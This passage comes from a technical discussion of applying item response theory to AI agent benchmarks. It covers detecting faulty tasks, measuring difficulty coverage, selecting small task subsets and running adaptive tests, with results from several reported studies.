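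A sound task can also have a low value, either because it depends on a different ability from the rest or by chance. In a bank of 100 sound, mid-difficulty tasks with a = 1 and an ability spread of one unit, each task should correlate with the rest at about 0.4. With 25 agents, about two of the 100 estimates would come out negative, and with 12 agents about ten. If the bank also contained five faulty tasks whose true correlation is zero, two or three of those would come out negative. Roughly half of the negative values would then be false alarms with 25 agents, and four in five with 12.

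The statistics should therefore only set the order in which people look at the tasks. A sensible review has four steps:

1. Rank the tasks by their correlation with the rest of the test, lowest first, and list separately the tasks that every agent failed.
2. Read the runs on the most suspicious tasks, starting with strong agents that failed and weak agents that passed.
3. Ask an expert in the field to decide whether the instruction, answer key, environment or grader has a specific fault.
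4. Repair or remove the faulty tasks, regrade every agent, refit the model and rank the tasks again.

The refit matters because the faulty tasks distorted the abilities used in the first ranking.

A language model can help review questions for faults. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions with their answer keys and several sample responses, and asked it to explain any fault it found. People had judged about 30 of the questions invalid, nearly all because of grading errors, and o1's "invalid" verdicts were right 98% of the time. But a fault in an hours-long agent run may not be as easy to spot as a mismatched number format.

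Tasks that every agent failed are also worth checking for faults. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) checked by hand the 27 questions that all the generative models in their panel got wrong. They judged that 22 had wrong labels and the other five had no clear best answer. Most of these questions asked which of two chatbot replies was better. On frontier science, universal failure is weaker evidence of a fault because the tasks may be too hard.

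### How often the flags are right

Truong and colleagues tested correlation statistics for finding faulty questions on nine benchmarks, each with results from 40 to 91 language models. On each benchmark, reviewers checked the 50 questions with the lowest average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 had real faults. This should be compared with a baseline, since about 30% of the first 100 GSM8K questions, taken without any ranking, were invalid.

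The scientific questions came from three medical sets, which two licensed medical professionals reviewed, and a mixed set that included college chemistry. In one chemistry question, a formatting error had turned a formula into the first answer option. This moved the right answer from second to third, but the answer key still listed the second. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is more than any of the scientific-agent tables listed earlier includes.

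Land and Bikel used a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d to the 3PL:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

They fitted each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. When d is 0, the chance of a pass falls towards zero as ability rises, as it would if the answer key were wrong. They flagged a question if the falling curve made its results more probable. Using 114 models, they flagged 874 of 19,164 questions from seven benchmarks. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% of the top 200 had wrong labels. Of all 874, 81% had wrong or debatable labels, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements, although people reviewed the strongest flags.

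GPQA Diamond was the main scientific set in the study. Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to judge its answers, so they assumed that the answer key was right throughout and counted the six of its 165 questions that were flagged as false alarms. On these six, weaker models seem to guess and stronger ones converge on the same option, which is wrong according to the key. Either a well-made distractor or an error in the key would produce this pattern, and only a specialist could tell which was the cause.

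Land and Bikel also repeated the analysis with smaller panels of models. The last column below shows the precision of a much simpler method, which ranks questions by how many of the ten strongest models missed them. For the smallest panels, this method counts misses by all the models.

| Models in the panel | Top 100 mislabelled, four-parameter method | Top 100 mislabelled, failures of the strongest models |
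|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

These figures are far too optimistic for an agentic benchmark. The top 100 are the most suspicious half per cent of about 19,000 questions, and having that many questions also makes the estimates of the models' abilities very precise. With only 100 tasks, a reviewer has to check a much larger share of the ranked list. But the table suggests that with 15 agents or fewer, counting the failures of the strongest agents works about as well as the elaborate fit.

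Mislabelled questions can also reveal suspicious results. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models, so it may have trained on the benchmark data.

In March 2026, Hardy and colleagues proposed new scalability coefficients, which measure how well each item fits with the others. To calculate the main coefficient, they find the non-decreasing function of one item that best predicts another, then compute the share of variance it explains. They make this share negative if the two items tend to move in opposite directions, and average it over all of an item's pairs to get the item's score. They compared methods by AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one.

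| Data | New coefficient | Average correlation | 2PL discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Five MMLU subjects, including chemistry | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Human tests, including a school science pilot | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The new coefficient is quick to compute, but on pass-or-fail results from AI models it hardly improves on an ordinary correlation. Some of the fault labels came from Truong and colleagues' review, in which people examined questions that correlations had flagged, which may favour similar statistics. In a benchmark with 95 sound tasks and five faulty ones, an AUC of 0.87 means about 12 sound tasks rank above a typical faulty one.

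None of the three studies includes agentic tasks. The 15 tasks with errors that Nadgir and colleagues found in CORE-Bench would make a good first test on agentic tasks.

### Sound tasks that look faulty

Deleting every task that has a low correlation with the rest changes what a benchmark measures. Suppose 90 of 100 tasks test plotting and ten test model training. In the full panel of the earlier example, the two abilities correlate at 0.8, and the training tasks look normal. Among the strong agents alone, the abilities correlate at about −0.05, so the ten training tasks have almost no correlation with the rest and top the list of possibly faulty tasks. If the analyst deletes them, the remaining 90 will look unidimensional because none of them tests model training.

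A task's correlation with the total score is most misleading when only an unusual agent can solve the task. Suppose one of 25 agents can read scientific images, and it alone solves three tasks. If its total score is one standard deviation below average, each of those tasks has a correlation of −0.20 with the total. The three tasks would look like the worst in the benchmark, even though they are the only ones that show that the agent can read scientific images.

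Hardy and colleagues suggest computing the coefficients separately for each topic when a benchmark covers several abilities. This helps if the topic labels match the abilities and each topic has enough tasks. For small benchmarks, a safer rule is to remove a task only when someone can name a fault in it without mentioning which agents passed. Under this rule, scores are published both with and without the removed tasks.

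### Mapping agents and tasks on one scale

Because ability and difficulty share a scale, an analyst can plot agents on one side of a line and tasks on the other. Psychometricians call this a Wright map, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes such maps for its benchmark of logical proofs. The test information curve gives the total information from all tasks at each level of ability. The table shows the map and the curve for an invented benchmark of 50 tasks with a = 1.

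| Position on the scale | Agents | Tasks | Test information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 12 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| −1 | 5 | 16 | 8.7 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 7.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5.7 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.53 |

Twelve of the 25 agents have an ability of 1 or 2, but only two tasks have those difficulties. The standard error at ability 2 is only moderately larger than elsewhere, because a task whose difficulty is one unit from an agent's ability provides 79% as much information as a perfectly matched task. Making the test as precise at ability 2 as at ability 0 would take about 14 new tasks of difficulty 2.

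The proof-benchmark paper also distinguishes two kinds of saturation that are easy to see on a map. In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score around 95% or more, so they sit above nearly all the tasks. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%. The paper argues that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete. That is fair if the benchmark is used to rank many models, but a laboratory choosing between the best two agents already learns little from a test with ceiling saturation.

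### Measuring coverage

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* summarizes the task side of the map with two numbers. Sun and colleagues fit a 1PL model, then rescale the difficulties so that a benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. To get the first number, they sort the difficulties, pair each with one of the same number of evenly spaced points, and average the distances. The second number is the largest gap between neighbouring items. For five items at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the evenly spaced points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the average distance is 0.22 and the largest gap is 0.7.

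The distance limits how far a benchmark can misstate one model's lead over another. If the lead changes by at most 0.5 (50 percentage points) over the whole difficulty scale, a benchmark with a distance of 0.178 can misstate the lead by at most about 9 points relative to a uniform set of tasks. Sun and colleagues treat 0.10 or more as large for either measure. The table shows their results for the science and agentic benchmarks among the 25.

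| Benchmark | Type | Items | Distance from uniform | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Science | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MMLU-Pro Biology | Science | 717 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | Science | 1,299 | 0.121 | 0.035 |
| MMLU-Pro Chemistry | Science | 1,132 | 0.114 | 0.072 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Agentic | 165 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
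| USACO (programming contests) | Agentic | 307 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Agentic | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Agentic | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |

The task difficulties in CORE-Bench Hard are the closest to uniform of all 25 benchmarks, and their largest gap is about what chance would produce. If 45 tasks fall at random between 0 and 1, with one at each end, the largest gap averages 0.10. USACO's largest gap is smaller, but it is about four times what chance would produce with 307 tasks. Uncertainty in the difficulties alone gives the largest gap a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041, depending on the benchmark.

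Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark can miss an improvement confined to a gap in difficulty, however many times evaluators run it. But under the 1PL no such improvement can exist, because any rise in ability raises the chance of success on every task. The theorem therefore matters only when training improves an AI model in a way the 1PL rules out. This happens, for example, when the AI model learns one new technique, but then the kind of task probably matters more than its difficulty.

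The uniform target is also open to question, because which tasks count as uniform depends on the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues present it as a default for evaluators who have no better target, and prove that it is the safest choice when nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ. But their proof defines the models' overall difference as an average over the same 0-to-1 scale, which already gives every stretch of difficulty equal weight. Tasks with difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 are evenly spaced on that measure of difficulty, but an agent at θ = 0 would fail them 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% of the time, so they are unevenly spaced by failure rate.

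Rescaling each benchmark to its own range also means that a benchmark on which every current agent scores near zero could match the uniform target perfectly. Neither measure accounts for the agents' abilities, so they can't replace the map.

Some evidence from mathematics supports the uniform target. Sun and colleagues pruned eight mathematics benchmarks towards it and compared each one's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. This pruning raised the average rank correlation from 0.890 to 0.930, while random pruning raised it to 0.895. One benchmark, Minerva-Math, accounts for about 60% of the gain. For scientific benchmarks, the purpose of the test is a better guide to task difficulty than the uniform target. A comparison of frontier agents needs most of its tasks near their ability, while a benchmark meant to last for years needs more hard tasks.

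### Filling gaps with rewritten questions

To fill a gap, Sun and colleagues use BenchFill, which aims for a difficulty midway between the two neighbouring items. A language model receives four existing questions of nearby difficulty, along with other examples and their difficulties, and writes four variants of each question. GPT-5.4 discards variants with wrong answers. The original 12 models then attempt the rest, and the program estimates each variant's difficulty while holding the models' abilities fixed. The best variants become starting points for the next round. The search stops when a variant's difficulty is within 0.01 of the target or after eight rounds. At least three human experts then check the final question.

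Sun and colleagues added three questions to each of eight benchmarks, and all 24 passed the human check. On average, the combined size of the three largest gaps fell by 33%, compared with 18% for the same number of variants written without this feedback. Three perfectly placed questions would have reduced it by 35%. The reduction was 30% on MMLU-Pro Biology, the only science benchmark, and none of the eight benchmarks was agentic.

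The new questions' estimated difficulties were on average 0.005 from their targets, but this overstates the precision. With 12 models and four runs each, the standard error of a difficulty estimate on MMLU-Pro Biology is at least 0.29 units, or about 0.05 on the rescaled scale if the difficulties span six units. Choosing the variant whose estimate is closest to the target also favours estimates that are close by chance.

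Sun and colleagues also tested whether filling a gap helps to detect progress. They fine-tuned three models to improve on problems near a difficulty gap in a 30-problem mathematics contest, and ran each problem 32 times before and after. None of the original contests showed a significant gain, but all three did with one BenchFill problem added. The reported averages imply that the added problem accounted for 23 of the 24 extra correct answers in one contest, 27 of 37 in another and 32 of 34 in the last. A single problem can't show whether a model improved at that level of difficulty or only on problems like that one.

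The method would be expensive for agentic work. Eight rounds produce up to 128 variants, so even running each of 12 agents only once per variant could take 1,536 runs to fill a single gap. Rewritten tasks also share material with their originals, which creates the local dependence described earlier. A cheaper way to get intermediate difficulties is to vary how much help an existing task provides, as CORE-Bench does with its three levels, and to treat the versions of one task as a testlet.

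## Choosing a small fixed set of tasks

Full runs of agentic benchmarks are expensive. Ndzomga put the cost of 242 agent evaluations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at about $46,000. The median evaluation on CORE-Bench Hard costs $66 in model fees, and one on GAIA can cost up to $2,829. Evaluators can use results from earlier agents to choose one smaller set of tasks for every new agent to attempt.

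### What the set is for

A set of tasks that ranks agents well can still predict their full scores poorly. Suppose a benchmark has 15 medium tasks and 30 hard ones, and an agent passes 60% of the medium tasks and 10% of the hard ones. Its full score is 12 out of 45, or 27%. The medium tasks alone might rank a group of agents correctly, but this agent would score 60% on them. To predict the full score directly, a set needs easy and hard tasks in roughly the same proportions as the benchmark.

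A decision that depends on an ability threshold needs tasks with difficulties near that threshold. If a laboratory will use an agent only when its ability exceeds 1, then 20 tasks with a = 1 and b = 1 give a standard error of 0.45 at an ability of 1. Matching this would take 35 tasks with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3.

Some evaluators don't need a ranking. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) aims to pick one software-engineering agent under a cost cap. Success depends on whether that agent is truly affordable and whether it can be distinguished from the best affordable agent using the data.

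Predicting scores usually takes more tasks than ranking does. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) reports that small subsets of time-series classification and language processing datasets often preserved the rankings, but strict limits on score error required larger subsets.

### Six selection rules

Most published methods are versions of one of these rules, where k is the number of tasks to keep:

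- Middle band: compute each task's pass rate among past agents and keep the tasks between two limits, such as 30% and 70%.
- Greatest total information: fit an IRT model, add up each task's Fisher information over the abilities of the past agents, and keep the k tasks with the highest totals.
- Greedy reduction of standard errors: start with an empty set and keep adding the task that most reduces the sum of the past agents' standard errors, given the tasks already chosen.
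- Spread over difficulty: sort the tasks by difficulty, cut the list into k groups of equal size, and keep the task closest to the median difficulty of each group.
- Representative clusters: group tasks with similar patterns of passes and failures, and keep the task nearest the centre of each cluster. A predicted score weights each task by its cluster's share of the benchmark.
- Random choice: draw k tasks at random. This needs no past results and is the natural baseline.

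The two rules that use Fisher information can choose different tasks. Suppose seven past agents have θ = 0 and three have θ = 3, and the benchmark has plenty of tasks at b = 0 and b = 3, all with a = 1. Summed over the ten agents, the total information is 1.89 for each task at b = 0 and 1.07 for each task at b = 3, so a set of ten chosen by total information has no hard tasks. The greedy rule picks seven tasks at b = 0 and three at b = 3. Compared with the first set, this raises the standard error of the weaker agents from 0.63 to 0.73 but lowers that of the stronger ones from 1.49 to 0.97.

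Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, compared several of these rules on six safety benchmarks. They chose each set using some of the language models, then used it to rank ten others. On a benchmark of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, the rank correlation between scores on 51 dialogues and full scores was 0.87 under the greedy rule, 0.78 under random choice and 0.68 under total information. But on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, random choice needed the fewest questions to reach a correlation of 0.90.

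Because small panels estimate discrimination badly, both information rules are safer with a 1PL fit.

### Keeping tasks with middling pass rates

Ndzomga ran the main test of a selection rule on agentic work, covering eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The rule keeps every task with a past pass rate between 30% and 70%. Ndzomga fixed these limits in advance to keep the tasks most informative about a typical past agent. If the agents' abilities have a standard deviation of 1, this range contains the tasks whose difficulty is within about one unit of the agents' average ability.

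Ndzomga repeatedly hid some agents, chose tasks using the others' results, and checked how well those tasks reproduced the full ranking. Each round hid one agent, one agent among those sharing a scaffold, a random fifth of the agents, or all the agents with one scaffold. In a further test, Ndzomga predicted each agent's result using only agents submitted earlier. The correlations below are averages over these tests, and the random sets are the same size as the band.

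| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks in the band | Rank correlation, middle band | Random sets, average | Random sets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
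| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SciCode | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

On CORE-Bench Hard, the rule cuts 45 tasks to 15. The rank correlation is 0.92 when one agent is held out, 0.91 for agents with an unseen scaffold, and 0.90 for later agents. The median cost of an evaluation would fall by $44, assuming every task costs the same.

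The middle band clearly beats random choice on CORE-Bench Hard, TAU-bench and Online Mind2Web. On the first four benchmarks in the table, it is within one standard deviation of the random average. Ndzomga's main argument for using the rule on those four is that an evaluator gets only one random draw, which may be a bad one.

Across the seven benchmarks other than SciCode, narrowing the band from 10–90% to 30–70% lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.98 to 0.95, and raised the share of tasks removed from 30% to 60%. A 45–55% band removed 90% of the tasks, but its correlations were lower and more variable.

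The rule fails on SciCode because so few of its tasks are in the band. For benchmarks with less than 10% of their tasks in the band, Ndzomga advises widening it to 25–75%, then to 15–85%, and running the full benchmark if that isn't enough. For SciCode, counting the subproblems solved in each task would probably help more.

Estimating the pass rates also takes data. Ndzomga considers five to ten full evaluations enough for a usable first estimate and about 15 enough for a stable one. With ten unrelated agents, a task with a true pass rate of 80% still has a 32% chance of an observed pass rate inside the band.

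### Tasks that are too easy for the strongest agents

The middle band suits an average past agent, but the next agent is likely to be better than average. Under the 1PL model, an agent three logits above a task's difficulty passes it 95% of the time, and the task's information falls from 0.25 to 0.045. Fifteen such tasks give a standard error of 1.21, compared with 0.52 for 15 well-matched tasks. Reaching 0.52 would take 83 of the easy tasks.

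The agent also has a 48% chance of passing all 15 tasks. Another agent one unit stronger has a 76% chance, so more than a third of the time both would get perfect scores, and the set couldn't separate them in those cases.

On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, the 15 tasks in the band are also the 15 easiest in Ndzomga's data, so past agents failed each of the other 30 more than 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 later passed 78% of the benchmark in Claude Code, before any regrading, so it must have passed at least 20 of those 30. The rule discards the tasks that are now most likely to separate strong agents.

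Keeping the hardest tasks instead was by far the worst rule in Ndzomga's tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.64, because tasks that every agent fails can't distinguish between agents. A better set for frontier agents consists of tasks that some of the strongest recent agents pass and others fail. Pass rates from only five or six such agents are very rough, so the set should be larger and include some harder tasks for future agents. Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full benchmark to check whether the set is out of date. If the rank correlation falls below 0.75, which can happen quite suddenly after a jump in capability, he recommends selecting a new set.

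### Why rankings survive when predicted scores do not

Ndzomga also predicted each agent's full score from the chosen tasks, using a regression fitted to past agents. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain) fell from 0.90 when one agent was held out to 0.65 for unseen scaffolds and 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents was held out. The rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.95.

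Shifting every agent's predicted score by the same amount preserves their order but can make R² much worse. Suppose three agents have full scores of 20%, 30% and 40%, and the predictions are 35%, 45% and 55%. The order is perfect, but R² is −2.4, far worse than predicting 30% for everyone. A new scaffold can cause such a shift, for example by helping every model with the kind of task that the small set contains. Stretching or compressing the gaps between agents also preserves their order.

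The choice of tasks can cause one too. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), Ling, Zhong and colleagues show that a randomly chosen set tends to be too easy or too hard for all models at once, because models find the same tasks difficult. The standard deviation of this common shift is

s = √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) × (standard deviation of the tasks' pass rates)

where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark. With 15 tasks out of 45 and pass rates that have a standard deviation of 0.3, s is 6.4 percentage points. About one random set in twenty would move the average score by more than 12 points. Testing more agents on the same set doesn't help, since they all share the shift.

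Part of Ndzomga's contrast may come from the small size of the test groups. On most of these benchmarks, a random fifth of the agents is only three to eight agents, and R² can fall sharply when a few agents happen to have similar scores. Changing the scaffold can also reverse rankings, as with Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. Ndzomga suggests that differences in ability are usually large enough to outweigh such effects, but the data can't confirm that explanation.

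### Predicting the full score

Work on shortening AI benchmarks began with question sets. tinyBenchmarks (Polo et al., 2024) selected representative questions by clustering their IRT parameters, and used 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU (She and Lin, *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, 2026). Metabench (Kipnis et al., 2025) is a sparse test of reasoning and knowledge. Many variants have appeared since. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) groups the fixed-set methods by whether they use the content of the items, the results of past models or a signal that takes little compute to get from the model under test. Recent comparisons have mostly tested whether these methods improve on random choice.

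The IRT method in tinyBenchmarks estimates an agent's ability from the small set and uses it to fill in the rest of the benchmark:

predicted score = (passes in the set + sum of predicted chances on the other tasks) / N

If an agent passes 9 of 15 chosen tasks and the IRT model predicts 4.5 passes on the other 30, the predicted score is 13.5 / 45, or 30%. A refinement called gp-IRT blends this prediction with a weighted average of the results on the chosen tasks. The weight on the average is B² / (V + B²), where B is the typical error of the IRT prediction on past runs and V is the sampling variance of the average. If B is 0.04 and the average has a standard error of 0.08, its weight is 0.2.

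These predictions work best when new models resemble old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 questions per new model. When the old and new models came from the same pool, gp-IRT had an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the average score on a random set of questions. They then fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. gp-IRT's error rose to 4.7 points, compared with 4.6 for random sets, and the error of a regression method that had done very well in the first test reached 13.6.

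Only one method still beat random choice on average, with an error of 4.0 points. It predicts the new model's result on every question, then corrects the average prediction by how far the predictions missed on the 50 questions actually run. This correction means that bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't cause a lasting bias.

Results on agentic benchmarks are similar. Ling and colleagues kept a fifth of the tasks in each of ten benchmarks and found an average error of 3.65 points for random sets, 3.80 for tinyBenchmarks, and 3.14 for their own method, BestRand. BestRand draws 128 random sets and keeps the one on which five earlier models' average scores come closest to their scores on a larger pool of tasks. This filters out unusually easy or hard sets, the main risk of a single random draw, and an evaluator with a response matrix can do it without new model runs.

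Choosing tasks that span the range of difficulty addresses the same problem directly. She and Lin tried this on 574 runs of a data-analysis agent in everyday use, using the earlier half of the runs to choose questions and the later half to test them. With 200 of the benchmark's 519 questions, the error was 1.40 points using gp-IRT, compared with 1.79 for random sets and more than 2 for clustering. Random sets needed more than 250 questions to match the 1.40-point error.

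The same 200 questions also beat random sets on 299 runs of five other agent families, without refitting. This is encouraging evidence for a rule that needs only a rough ranking of questions by difficulty, which even small panels can provide. She and Lin did not test decisions at a threshold, such as whether to release a new version.

### Checks that flatter a small set

A small set of tasks looks better than it is if it is tested on the same agents used to choose it. In a Stanford course project, *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, Ramprasath reports that the most informative 5% of a set of MMLU questions reproduces the ranking of up to 91 models with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for random questions. But the informative questions were chosen using those same models' results. Some fitted discriminations exceeded 100, a sign of separation, and such questions are bound to reproduce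 the ranking of the models used to fit them.

Using test results to choose between methods causes a milder version of this effect. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate computers, compared several task-selection methods by leaving out one agent at a time and kept the best. The chosen method's score in those tests is therefore slightly optimistic.

The test is also too easy when near-copies of a model fall on both sides of the split. None of Ndzomga's tests held out whole model families, and holding out a scaffold still leaves the same models in the data under other scaffolds. This probably matters little for a rule as crude as the middle band, but more for clustering, greedy selection and regression.

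A small set can also achieve a high rank correlation mostly by ranking the weak agents correctly. If it reverses the order of the top five of 25 agents and ranks the rest correctly, the rank correlation is still 0.985, but someone using the set to choose among those five would pick the worst of them. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, suggest reporting the smallest difference between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which a small set ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs among 32 models of similar size were too close to rank reliably. On most of their benchmarks, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the other methods once the set had about 250 questions, which is more tasks than most agentic benchmarks have.

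If two agents each have about a 50% chance of solving each task in a 15-task agentic set, the better agent's chance must be about 15 percentage points higher for it to come out ahead 80% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

Finally, the small set is part of the full benchmark, so chance results on its tasks affect both scores. Suppose all models were equally able, with a 50% chance of passing each of 15 tasks and a 10% chance of passing each of another 30. The score on the 15 middling tasks would still correlate with the full score at 0.76, because those tasks produce most of its variation. A random set of 15 would correlate at about 0.58. The middling tasks would therefore appear to work better than a random set, even though the models didn't differ in ability.

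This could explain part of Ndzomga's result. The three benchmarks on which the middle band clearly beats random choice are also the three with the weakest correlations between tasks, where luck makes up more of the full score. But selection may actually matter more on such benchmarks, because many of their tasks measure ability poorly. Comparing scores on the small set with scores on tasks outside it would help separate the two explanations.

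A sound validation avoids all of these problems with results that the evaluator already has:

1. Hold out whole model families, or all agents released after a certain date.
2. Choose the tasks, and any settings of the method, using only the remaining agents.
3. Compare the held-out agents' results on the chosen tasks with their results on the other tasks, or with fresh runs of the full benchmark.
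4. Do the same for a thousand random sets of equal size, and report how many of them do better than the chosen set.
5. Repeat the comparison for the strongest agents alone, and report the smallest gap that the set can detect.

If the benchmark covers several domains, the random sets should have the same number of tasks from each domain as the chosen set. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) shows why with its 40-task short version, which has five tasks for each of eight dimensions. The team tested the selection method 40 times, each time choosing tasks using half of the 24 leaderboard entries and scoring the other half. Any balanced set of that size kept most of the ranking, and careful selection mainly reduced the error in the scores.

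Random sets can closely reproduce the full ranking even on mixed agentic work. Hardy and colleagues drew 15 tasks at random from each of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks and averaged the results. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.93 with the full one and cost an estimated 82% less to produce. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.98. They add that a ranking can match the full one without being valid, since a small set inherits the full benchmark's faulty tasks and its dependence on particular scaffolds.

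## Choosing tasks adaptively during a test

In an adaptive test, an agent's results so far determine which task it gets next, so a strong agent soon moves on to hard tasks and a weak one to easy tasks. Evaluators can still compare two agents that ran different tasks, because the IRT model places all the tasks on one scale.

### The algorithm

An adaptive test needs a bank of tasks that the analyst has already calibrated. It then works as a loop:

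1. Choose a starting estimate of the agent's ability. The usual choice is zero, the average of the calibration panel. For a new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold, the sum of the two abilities that *Agent psychometrics* estimates is probably a better start.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused task at the current estimate, and pick the task with the most. In a Rasch bank, this is the task whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
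3. Run the agent on that task and grade the result.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the results so far, keeping the task parameters fixed, and calculate the standard error.
5. End the test if the results satisfy the stopping rule. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Suppose a Rasch bank has eight tasks, with difficulties of −1.6, −0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.7, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.3. The example below estimates ability by maximum likelihood with no prior. That estimate would be infinite after a single pass, so the example instead moves it up or down by one unit until the agent has both a pass and a failure.

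| Round | Difficulty of the task | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Pass | 1.00 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Fail | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Pass | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | Fail | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 5 | −0.4 | Pass | 1.10 | 0.97 |

By round 5 the bank has no well-matched tasks left, and the closest remaining task is 1.3 units too easy. Running the last three tasks as well would reduce the standard error only to about 0.84. Five tasks drawn at random would typically have given a standard error of about 1.06, so adaptive choice helped a little.

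Many programs use a prior instead of the one-unit steps. With a standard normal prior, the estimate after the first passed task would be about 0.4. A prior makes estimates steadier, but in short tests it pulls the estimates for very strong or very weak agents towards the average.

### What a small bank allows

A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 1/0.3², or 11.1. A Rasch task provides at most 0.25, so the test needs at least 45 perfectly matched tasks, as many as CORE-Bench Hard contains. A task with a discrimination of 2 provides up to 1, so 12 matched tasks are enough. Both counts use the scale of the Rasch formula and no prior. A standard normal prior adds one unit of information, which would reduce the 45 tasks to 41.

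Real task difficulties are spread out, so running all the tasks in a 45-task benchmark usually gives a standard error above 0.3. The next table shows the standard error from different sets of tasks, assuming 45 Rasch tasks with difficulties spaced evenly from −3 to 3. The adaptive column is a best case, in which the test finds the 15 tasks closest in difficulty to the model's ability without wasting any runs.

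| Agent's ability | 15 tasks, adaptive | 15 tasks, fixed set from −1 to 1 | 15 tasks, random | All 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

An adaptive test works better than a fixed set of medium-difficulty tasks for agents far from the average, which include most new frontier agents. For an average agent, it can't beat the fixed set. If evaluators already know roughly how strong an agent is, they can get much of the benefit of adaptive testing by choosing a fixed set of suitable difficulty.

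### Stopping rules

The standard rule ends the test when the standard error falls below a target. On a small bank this may never happen, so the test also needs a maximum length. Li and colleagues, whose Q3 checks were described earlier, set a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500 for their adaptive tests. They tried targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With targets of 0.2 and 0.3, tests on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag averaged 30 questions, so they generally ended as soon as they reached the minimum length.

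If the aim is to rank agents, the test can stop once it has separated them. Balkır and colleagues calculate the probability that agent i is better than agent j as

P(θ_i > θ_j) = Φ((θ̂_i − θ̂_j) / √(SE_i² + SE_j²))

where θ̂ is an estimated ability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their test ends when a two-sided 95% criterion separates every pair of neighbours in the ranking, or when the money runs out. For two agents whose estimates are two units apart, eight well-matched Rasch tasks each are enough. If they are one unit apart, they need 31 each.

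This rule used 32% fewer items than giving every model as many as the longest test in its group, but Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, fell slightly from 0.78 to 0.75. Some tests stopped because they reached the budget of about 20 items per model, whereas the rule alone would have needed roughly 30 to 100. As a result, the test left 51% of pairs tied, compared with 26% after a full evaluation. It correctly ordered 99% of the pairs it separated.

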